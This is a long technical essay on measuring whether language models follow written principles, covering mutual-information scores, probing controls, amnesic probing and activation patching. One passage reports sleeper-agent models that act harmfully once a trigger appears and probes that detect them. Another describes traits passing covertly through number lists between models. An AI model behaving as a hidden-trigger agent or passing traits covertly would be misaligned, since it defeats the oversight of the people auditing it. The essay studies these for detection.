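A score of 0.094 nats means the player gave the right principle a probability of about 0.37 on average (the geometric mean), compared with 0.33 for guessing. The figure is also about 0.37 for the low-index model. Yet TruthfulQA accuracy rose by 12 percentage points in the high-index model and fell by 14 in the low-index one. If the contrastive score were a good proxy for adherence to principles about accuracy, the two models should have been about equally truthful.

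The benchmarks are imperfect too. The TruthfulQA score depends on how closely the wording of a reply matches reference answers. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the high-index model replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful on the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from declining to answer. All five models scored below the 25% that guessing among GPQA's four options would give, perhaps because many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could recognise. Adding random noise to the reward improved GPQA by almost five points even though the reward involved no principle, so gains of that size need not be related to principles.

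### A bound or a diagnostic

Seneque and colleagues call the contrastive scores "valid mutual-information lower bounds" in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the same kind of score as "a diagnostic contrastive score, not a calibrated MI estimate". They explain that the score is a bound only if the shadow principles follow the distribution of true principles for that question. The program instead draws them uniformly from the ABC list.

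The appendix may be too cautious here. The true principle also comes from the ABC list, so if the program draws it uniformly and independently of the question, the true and shadow principles have the same distribution and the game is fair.

Filtering could still make the guessing game unfair. The results cover only "clean" replies, which are correctly formatted and low in entropy. If one principle produces such replies more often than another, that principle is a better guess before the player has read anything. The paper is inconsistent about the entropy filter, because its methods section describes the "clean" score as having none.

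ENIGMA's scoring function causes a different problem because it divides each reply's log-probability by its length in tokens. This can make the bound extremely loose, though still valid, since the bound holds for any scoring function in a fair game. Suppose a 100-token reply is about two million times as probable under its own principle as under either shadow principle. A player with the exact likelihoods would be virtually certain of the answer and score almost 1.10 nats. Dividing by length reduces the log-probability advantage from 14.5 nats to 0.145, and the score drops to about 0.094. ENIGMA's low scores could therefore occur even when replies reveal their principle almost perfectly.

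Low scores are also compatible with a model that follows the ABC's standards as a whole. Four of the nine principles concern fairness between perspectives, and the training questions come from a general reasoning dataset rather than journalism. A model that had thoroughly absorbed all nine might answer an arithmetic question the same way whichever principle was in the prompt, and would then score zero. A high score would show only that the model distinguishes the ABC's principles from each other, because the candidates include no opposing principle.

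### What the information is about

Seneque and colleagues respond to the mismatch between the scores and TruthfulQA by arguing that the content of the information matters more than its amount. On their account, the high-index model learned something relevant to truthfulness, while the low-index model picked up superficial features that helped on GPQA.

Research on a related problem, inferring written principles from people's choices between pairs of responses, supports the general point. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares two sets of inferred principles that predicted held-out choices almost equally well but differed in meaning. The comparison shows that a score doesn't always determine what the principles say. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers picked this pair for its matching accuracies.

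That explanation is harder to accept for ENIGMA's own results. One version of the score identifies the principle from a model's reply, and the other identifies the reply from the principle. Seneque and colleagues treat a larger gap between the two as a sign of superficial learning. They say the low-index model has the larger gap, but in their table its gap is 0.102, compared with 0.140 for the high-index model.

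It is also unclear how the two training runs differed. Both used the same nine ABC principles. As the paper describes the procedure, every prompt contains an ABC principle and the shadow principles come from the same list, so the opposing principles play no part in training. Unless the code uses them somewhere the paper doesn't mention, rewriting them can't have caused the difference in truthfulness. The other explanation is ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers mention such variation but publish no error bars. Several runs with each set of opposing principles would help settle the question.

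Even if the difference is real, two principle sets are too few to show that the index predicts performance, and the low-index model did better on GPQA. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one small model, on one dataset, with one set of human-written principles. They expect the method to work at much larger scales but haven't tested this.

### What to report about the negatives

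Anyone who publishes a contrastive score should list every candidate and say how often each is the true principle. They should explain how the program draws the negatives, whether the true principle can appear among them, and whether all candidates share the same question. They should also say who wrote the replies and which replies the researchers excluded. Finally, they should give the scoring function, including any division by length, and the score's ceiling with its units. Seneque and colleagues provide much of this, including both sets of opposing principles and the prompts that produced them.

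Such a score would be easier to interpret alongside two others. The first is the score of a player who sees the candidates but not the reply, which averages no more than zero in a fair game but would be close to the ceiling in the French example. The second is the score with a different set of negatives, ideally including some chosen to test a specific alternative explanation.

For honesty, one negative might be "be honest when the user can check". Distinguishing it from "be honest" would require the two values to produce different replies from the model when the user can't check.

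## What it means that a principle can be decoded

A player who wins the guessing game more often than chance has decoded the principle from the reply. In general, a property is decodable if some reader can predict it better than chance from a model's replies or activations. The reader may be a person, another language model or a small classifier. Decoding alone doesn't show what the reader picked up on, nor does it establish the fourth premise, that the model uses what a reader can decode.

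A reader's success puts a floor under the mutual information. If the reader gives the true principle a probability of q(c|y) after seeing reply y, then

H(C) − average of [−log q(c|y)] ≤ I(C;Y)

A reader that only names its best guess also provides a floor. With ten equally likely principles, a reader that is right 40% of the time shows that the replies carry at least 0.45 bits about the principle. (The replies in the test must be new to the reader, which could otherwise have memorised the answers.)

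Failing to decode a principle from a model's replies does not set an upper limit on how much information the replies contain about it. A reader who knows only English may do no better than chance on replies in Finnish, even though a reader who knows Finnish could find the information. A failed attempt is evidence that the information is absent only to the extent that the reader would have found it if it were there.

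### Replies and activations

If a reader can decode a randomly assigned principle from a model's replies, the principle affects the model's behaviour. The effect might be only a change in punctuation.

Decoding a principle from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model uses it. A probe may read an instruction from the activations because the model processed the words, even if the model ignores the instruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that activations can contain "leftover" information that later computation never uses.

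Any information about the principle in a reply must first pass through the activations, so the activations as a whole carry at least as much of it as the reply does. They may carry far more, and the extra information has no effect on what the model writes.

The gap can be just as large in an unprompted measurement. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same principle, with the examples in a different order. The copies may behave identically in every respect that matters, but their parameters and activations will differ slightly, and a probe could learn to tell them apart.

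### What a reader can pick up from a reply

Randomly assigning principles rules out some misleading clues. For example, if the experimenter asks the same questions under every principle, a reader can't identify the principle from the question. But random assignment doesn't rule out misleading clues in the reply itself. The principle may change the reply's length, tone or stock phrases, and these can reveal the principle even if they aren't the effect that interests the experimenter.

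In SAMI's dialogue experiment, Fränken and colleagues report that average response length grew during training, which they attribute to a normalisation step in their loss that implicitly rewards longer responses. Longer responses don't in themselves reveal anything about the constitution, but they do if length grows more under some constitutions than others. This is plausible here because the helpful constitutions call for detail and the unhelpful ones for vagueness. The published averages don't separate the constitutions, so they can't show whether it happened.

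However, response length can't fully explain SAMI's rising scores. In the summarisation experiment with principles written by Claude Opus, responses became shorter during training, but the lower bound on mutual information still rose.

The sample replies also contain marker phrases. When someone asked for pranks to play with a pen, the trained model began its refusal of harmful pranks with "As per the constitution". When someone asked for an actor's email address, it replied that providing personal information was "not within the scope of my constitution". The untrained model also declined to give the address but did not mention a constitution.

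A request for a pumpkin pie recipe shows more directly how a phrase can reveal a principle. The trained model introduced its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe itself was much like the untrained model's, with a different kind of tinned milk and a slightly shorter baking time. The words "detailed and insightful" come from the constitution and appear in three of the four constitutions in the experiment. If a model copied them into every reply under those three and never under the fourth, a reader could recover 0.81 of the available 2 bits from the phrase alone.

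Some differences are less superficial. When asked how to pick a lock, the untrained model started listing tools, while the trained one declined and suggested a locksmith. A reader could notice this change from the decisions alone. The printed examples all use the helpful-and-harmless constitution, so they don't show how much of SAMI's score comes from decisions and how much from phrases.

Whether a clue is superficial also depends on the principle. For "use pirate jargon", the vocabulary is the required behaviour. But SAMI's later experiment combined principles, and one example constitution required both empathy and pirate jargon. A reader could distinguish this constitution from one that required empathy in formal language by looking for "matey" in the summary, without learning whether the summary was empathetic.

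### Controls for replies

An experimenter can test whether a particular clue explains a score. For length, L, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(C;Y) = I(C;L) + I(C;Y|L)

because the reply determines its own length. If the full replies carry 1.5 bits about the constitution and their lengths alone carry 0.5, the other 1 bit must come from something besides length. In practice, both figures come from imperfect readers, so the difference is only an estimate.

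Comparing only replies of similar length is simpler but can mislead. A short reply written under "be thorough" is unusual, and may be short because it is a refusal. Requesting the same length, say 100 words, under every principle is safer, although this can't work if the principle is "be concise".

Fränken and colleagues also corrected for length, but they did so because GPT-4, their judge, tends to favour long answers. They split the comparisons into those where the trained model's answer was longer and those where it wasn't, calculated a win rate for each group, and averaged the two. For example, suppose the trained model's answer is longer in 80% of comparisons, and it wins 80% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its raw win rate is 74%, and its corrected rate is 65%. This correction applies only to the judge's verdicts, so a difference in length still counts like any other difference in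 the mutual information bound.

To control for marker phrases, the experimenter can delete them or have another model rewrite each reply in neutral language. If that model can't see the principle, it can't add information about it, so any remaining success at decoding the principle must come from something that survived the rewriting. But a careless rewrite may also remove the behaviour of interest. The strictest version reduces each reply to the decision it contains, such as whether the model refused. Fränken and colleagues removed one kind of marker, responses beginning "I'm sorry", but they did this when generating training data, to prevent the model from becoming evasive.

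Paraphrasing the principles tests whether the reader relies on words copied from them. The experimenter trains the reader on replies written under "be detailed and insightful" and tests it on replies written under "be thorough and thoughtful". The reader should fail if it relied on the phrase "detailed and insightful", but still succeed if it relied on the depth of the explanations.

Testing a reader on held-out topics can also show what it relies on to tell a model's replies apart. A reader trained on questions about locks and burglary might learn that harmless replies mention locksmiths, which would be useless on questions about medicines. SAMI's held-out principles instead test whether the model can follow unfamiliar instructions.

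These controls can eliminate only the clues that the experimenter thinks of. A score that survives all four might still come from a fifth.

### Recoding and meaning

Mutual information can't distinguish a meaningful difference from a superficial one because it depends only on which replies occur with which principles, and how often. Suppose someone replaces every letter in a model's replies with the next letter of the alphabet. Each original reply corresponds to exactly one coded reply, so the probability of each principle given the reply is unchanged, and so is the mutual information. The same holds for any reversible recoding f:

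I(C;f(Y)) = I(C;Y)

A model that signals refusal with "banana" and agreement with "teapot" therefore scores as high as one that refuses and agrees in plain English.

This property caused confusion in research on images. In the late 2010s, several successful methods trained networks to produce useful summaries of images by maximising estimates of mutual information, and it was natural to credit the mutual information for their success. Tschannen and colleagues tested this explanation in 2019 with images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half, recoded the top and bottom with separate networks, and trained the networks to raise an estimate of the mutual information between the two outputs. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the recoded top half. From the top half's raw pixels, a linear classifier was right about 85% of the time.

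In one experiment, researchers trained networks that can only recode their input reversibly, so the true mutual information stayed at its maximum throughout training. The estimate rose anyway, and the linear classifier became more accurate. The researchers then trained a reversible network to make the classifier's job as hard as possible. Accuracy fell below the 85% for raw pixels, although the true mutual information still hadn't changed. They note that compressing the images into PNG files would probably have a similar effect, because the compression loses nothing but produces a stream of bits that a linear classifier can hardly use.

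Tschannen and colleagues also compared critics, the networks that score pairs in the estimate. More powerful critics gave higher estimates, which were closer to the true value, but simpler critics produced more useful representations. They concluded that the success of these methods depended largely on the design of the networks and estimators, and was only loosely connected to mutual information.

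### Usable information

Later work built the reader's limitations into the measure. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, these messages can carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would eventually decrypt them, even though they are useless to someone without the key.

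Their measure requires the researcher to specify a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about C given X is then the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve:

H_V(C|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](c)

H_V(C) is the same quantity for readers that don't see X, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X)

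If the family includes every possible reader, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a model has two activations, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. They have the same sign when the principle is "be concise" and opposite signs when it is "be thorough". Together they carry 1 bit of information about the principle. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the two, recovers 0 bits, while a probe that can multiply them recovers the full bit.

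If a later layer of the network multiplies the two activations and stores the result, a linear probe on that layer will also get 1 bit. This computation has created usable information, which is impossible with ordinary mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same general point that when a representation encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form, total information can be high while usable information is low.

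*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of the measure for single examples. It is the log-probability that the best reader with the input assigns to the right answer, minus the log-probability that the best reader without the input assigns to it. A negative value means that the input misled the reader. For principles, this version could show whether a high average comes from most replies or from a few that quote the constitution.

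Xu and colleagues also show that it is risky to conclude that information is absent because one type of classifier can't find it. Some methods try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from data by training until a particular type of classifier can no longer predict it. In one test, the researchers applied one of these methods, and a different type of classifier, a small neural network, still recovered the attribute with a score of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

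Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information when the family of decoders is simple. But the result depends on the family, and nobody knows which family is right for activations. Ideally, it would contain the functions that the model's later layers can apply to the information, but those are part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

### When the probe does the work

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results for each possible label, and converts the totals into probabilities. More powerful probes add one or more hidden layers between the activations and the totals.

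*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) reviews the arguments for linear and more powerful probes. Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so they may well encode some properties in ways that a linear probe will miss, especially in their early and middle layers. A probe that resembles the model may also give a better idea of what the model can use. The argument against powerful probes is that they can learn a task themselves. The paper's extreme example is a language model trained to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is technically a probe, but few people would conclude from its captions that the image network can write.

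Decoding a principle from activations can mislead because activations preserve much of the prompt's text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model recognises that a request conflicts with privacy. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the text of the request from the activations and detect the conflict itself. Its success would then confirm that the request raises a privacy issue, which the researcher already knew, without showing that the model recognises the conflict.

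Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the context.
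3. Train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on real parts of speech. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
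| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one predicts random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

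The method assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper's probe gets the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. Prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A pretrained model may itself be good at learning arbitrary associations, in which case high accuracy on a control task is partly due to the model.

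### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how complex a probe has to be as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, she can send a short message, but Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

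One version of the method avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks)

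A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a shorter total code length than one that needs thousands, even if both end up equally accurate.

The clearest result comes from ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A standard probe predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real parts of speech (93.7%). This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, whereas part of speech can also depend on context. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302,000 for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones, which correctly ranks the real tags as better encoded. It gave that ranking for this layer with all ten probe designs tested, while accuracy gave the wrong ranking with eight of them.

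Voita and Titov also kept ELMo's lowest layer and replaced the weights above it with random numbers. A probe on the first layer of the real network predicted parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy, and a probe on the randomised network reached 95.7%. Most of the information needed for these predictions was available from the words themselves and a random mixture of their neighbours. The description lengths separated the two networks much more clearly, at 192,000 bits for the real network and 294,000 for the randomised one.

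A probe can compress the labels only if they share mutual information with the activations, since the expected saving can't exceed that mutual information. But activations may carry a lot of information about a principle and still not allow compression, because the information is in a form so complicated that describing the probe takes more bits than it saves.

### Current practice with probes

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, applies Hewitt and Liang's random tags to parts of speech in several languages. For other kinds of labels, researchers must work out which shortcut a probe might take and design a control around it.

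*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states from the same position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, meaning they scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where a perfect score is 0.5 above guessing.

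A similar control could work for principles. If the dataset contains several versions of each request, the researcher can label each request with a random principle and use the same label for all its versions. A probe that does well on this task is recognising requests.

Suppose a researcher has only fifty court cases, labelled by how central free expression is to each, and records 4,000 activations for each case. With so many more activations than cases, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. The researcher has to test the probe on cases it hasn't seen, and repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels to see how often a probe scores as well by chance. Passing this test shows that the activations track the labels, but not that the model has a concept of free expression, because cases about free expression are also more likely to mention newspapers.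 A classifier trained only on the words of each case would show how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels.

Barez and colleagues recommend using control tasks and the simplest adequate probe, reporting results for every layer, and repeating runs with different random seeds. They also recommend testing whether the model uses the information the probe finds, for example with amnesic probing, which removes that information and checks whether behaviour changes. They consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probing results alone.

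They do think probes are valuable for detection. In one of their examples, researchers studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then do something harmful. A simple linear probe distinguished triggered from untriggered cases with a score above 0.99. The researchers had built it without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, only by comparing activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. A warning system like this can work even if the model never uses the direction that the probe detects, as long as the direction and the harmful behaviour continue to occur together.

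### Cats in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning suggests that reading a model's output may not reveal every trace of a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the resulting lists, which contained no explicit mention of cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession and, when asked for its favourite animal, might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in smaller open models.

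The numbers must have carried information about the teacher's trait, because they were the student's only contact with the teacher, and processing them can't add information about their source. If students trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers become fonder of cats than students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers, the mutual information between trait and numbers is above zero, even if no one can see a pattern.

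Each number can carry very little information. Suppose one teacher writes the digit 7 in 10% of positions and another does so in 11%. A single digit carries about 0.0002 bits about which teacher wrote it, and no one reading a page of numbers would notice the difference. But someone who knew to count the sevens in 10,000 digits could identify the teacher about 95% of the time. The real pattern is presumably more complicated, and an auditor wouldn't know what to count.

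The case also shows that a preference can be decoded from outputs that give the model no chance to act on it. Continuing a list of numbers doesn't involve cats, so even a perfect reader of those lists would learn nothing about how the teacher behaves when a choice does involve them. The teacher's obsession with cats came from its prompt, whereas the student shows it without one.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, whether a student picks up the trait depends on the training method, even though the information in the numbers is the same. An auditor could still test for a hidden trait by fine-tuning a model on the suspect output and then asking it about animals. Praise for cats would be strong evidence of a hidden trait, but its absence would be weak evidence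 against one, since the trait passes on only some of the time and the auditor has to guess which traits to ask about.

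## Testing whether decodable information is used

The fourth premise is that the model uses the information a probe can decode from it. One way to test whether information can be decodable but unused is to train a network on a task where some property is useless, then check whether a probe can decode that property anyway.

### Information the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with small networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks on only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of mixed-tense pairs. They then trained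 probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones using each network's internal representation of a sentence.

With one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-only training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers repeated the test with other designs and two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. The gap between the two kinds of training was always less than three percentage points.

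Much of the information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words at a network's input. These networks started with embeddings already trained on other text. With random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61% in networks trained on the full dataset. But even with random embeddings, past-only and mixed training gave similar results (63.1% and 63.8%).

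They also built an artificial task in which a network had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still identify the strings with a "c" far more accurately than chance, although less accurately when the network had fewer internal units.

A probe can therefore decode information that the model does not use at all. A model causally uses a piece of information if changing only that information changes the model's behaviour. Testing this requires an intervention, and the main difficulty is changing that information without changing anything else.

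### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the model BERT to test whether its predictions depended on that property. BERT predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. In the main experiment it could also see the word itself, so it was right 94% of the time.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the part of speech from BERT's final activations.
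2. Delete the directions the probe relies on. For a single direction w, the activations h become h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which contains nothing along w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common part of speech. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.
4. Feed the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
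5. Delete the same number of random directions from the original activations, and compare the damage.

Deleting random directions serves as a control because deleting anything from the activations may worsen the model's performance. If random deletion worsens performance as much as targeted deletion, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
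|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could read the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did no harm. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, yet deleting them did the most damage. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance (about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87). That is weak evidence on its own, because with six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The two phrase-boundary results are more persuasive because each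 directly shows readable information that the model didn't need.

A finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the layer and task tested. BERT didn't need information about phrase boundaries at the layer Elazar and colleagues tested, but they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, as it does in training, deleting information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.3%.

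The table also shows a problem with the method. The damage increases with every increase in the number of deleted directions, from 22 to 738. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind.

### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties with more precise tools. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label, such as "noun", subtracts the average for all the other labels, and deletes the resulting direction. LEACE uses a different calculation, which is proven to remove all linear information about the property. Both methods delete one direction per label, which meant 12 directions for coarse parts of speech, compared with 240 when the researchers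 re-ran INLP.

The table gives word accuracy after targeted deletion, with random deletion in brackets. The unaltered model scored 94.1%.

| Property | INLP, re-run | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

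With INLP, random deletion harmed BERT's performance more than targeted deletion did for two of the three properties, so by the method's own standard those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. With the newer tools, targeted deletion did more harm for all three properties, and random deletion did almost none. BERT seems to use all three, but much less than the original figures implied. Deleting grammatical relations lowered its performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and fine-grained parts of speech now appear to matter most.

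As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for every property. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other information. The re-run left out named entities and phrase boundaries, partly because the data were unavailable, so it doesn't help settle whether probe accuracy and use are related.

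### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activations in place of that component's own.
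3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component carries something that matters for recalling the location. The same procedure works for a principle in a prompt. A researcher could save activations from a run with "be concise", insert them into a run of the same request with "be thorough", and see whether the reply gets shorter.

Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the component alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the saved activations and the current ones, the patched activations are

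h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Deletion tests whether the model needs the information, and patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the components it names are both necessary and sufficient. They add that a small set of components rarely passes both tests and typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

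### Incomplete and damaging interventions

An intervention can leave some of the target information behind or damage information it wasn't meant to touch. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both problems. BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where "locks" is right and "lock" is wrong. The interventions targeted the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and were meant to preserve that of the noun nearest the gap, "keys".

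Separate "validation" probes, trained on different data from the probes behind the interventions, read both properties before and after each intervention. Completeness measures how close the reading of the target comes to the intended one. If the intervention changes singular to plural, the validation probe should be certain of "plural". If it removes the property, the probe should give each option 50%. Selectivity measures how little the reading of the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different quantity.) Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

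R = 2CS / (C + S)

This is low if either part is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well merely because it does no damage.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
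| RLACE | removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These scores are for BERT's last layer. No method was reliable in every layer, and the nonlinear methods did best in the first nine.

AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the large gap between them comes from AlterRep switching a value where INLP removes it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because removal produces activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. They take this as a reply to critics of causal probing in general, whose evidence came mostly from removal methods. A principle in a prompt is easier to remove than grammatical number, because a prompt without the principle is a normal input and a researcher can patch activations from it.

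More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's behaviour more. AlterRep cut its accuracy on verb forms from 98.6% to nearly zero. A small effect after a removal may therefore mean only that the removal was weak. The reliability scores are also limited, because the experiment checked for damage to only one other property. An intervention that spared that property might have damaged another that wasn't tested.

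### When removal changes nothing

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tried amnesic probing on a task where the features that determine the correct answer are known. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs only in a noun. "I have a dog" implies "I have an animal", but "I don't have a dog" doesn't imply "I don't have an animal". The answer depends only on how the two nouns are related and whether the context, such as a negation, reverses the direction of the inference.

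The main model answered 79.8% of the questions correctly. Removing the relation between the nouns changed its accuracy by 0.06 points, and removing the effect of the context changed it by 0.09 points. Removing both raised it by 0.32 points. By the usual reasoning, the model used neither of the two things that determine the answer.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the correct label and deleted the probes' directions from the activations until a probe's accuracy fell from 78% to about 41%. The model's accuracy dropped by 1.6 points. Its own classifier still got 78% right from the same activations, so the information must have remained in some form the classifier could use. In a second model, the same removal lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

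Rozanova and colleagues think the models store this information redundantly and that the method deleted too few directions to affect it. They propose the opposite intervention, "mnestic" probing, which deletes everything except the directions the probes rely on. Accuracy rose quickly as they restored directions linked to the answer, the relation between the nouns, or the combination of the two features. Restoring directions for the context feature alone raised accuracy little faster than restoring random ones. Results with random directions were erratic, and as few as three sometimes restored full performance, so a single random baseline isn't enough.

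Removing one activation at a time can fail to reveal that a network uses a piece of information if another activation carries the same information. Suppose two activations, A and B, are both 1 when the prompt contains "be concise" and 0 when it contains "be thorough", and the network gives a short reply if either is 1. A probe can decode which principle the prompt contains perfectly from either activation, and each carries 1 bit about it. But if a researcher sets only A to 0 during a "be concise" run, B is still 1 and the reply is still short. The reply is also short if only B is set to 0. A researcher who tests the activations one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

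Two other networks have the same activations. One gives a short reply only if A and B are both 1, and the other ignores A.

| The reply is short if | Set A to 0 in a "concise" run | Set A and B to 0 | Copy A = 1 into a "thorough" run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | no change | reply becomes long | reply becomes short |
| A and B are both 1 | reply becomes long | reply becomes long | no change |
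| B is 1 | no change | reply becomes long | no change |

Removing A has no effect in the first network, which uses A, or in the third, which doesn't. Patching A distinguishes those two, but it would miss the use of A in the second network, which removal detects. A researcher needs both tests to tell all three apart.

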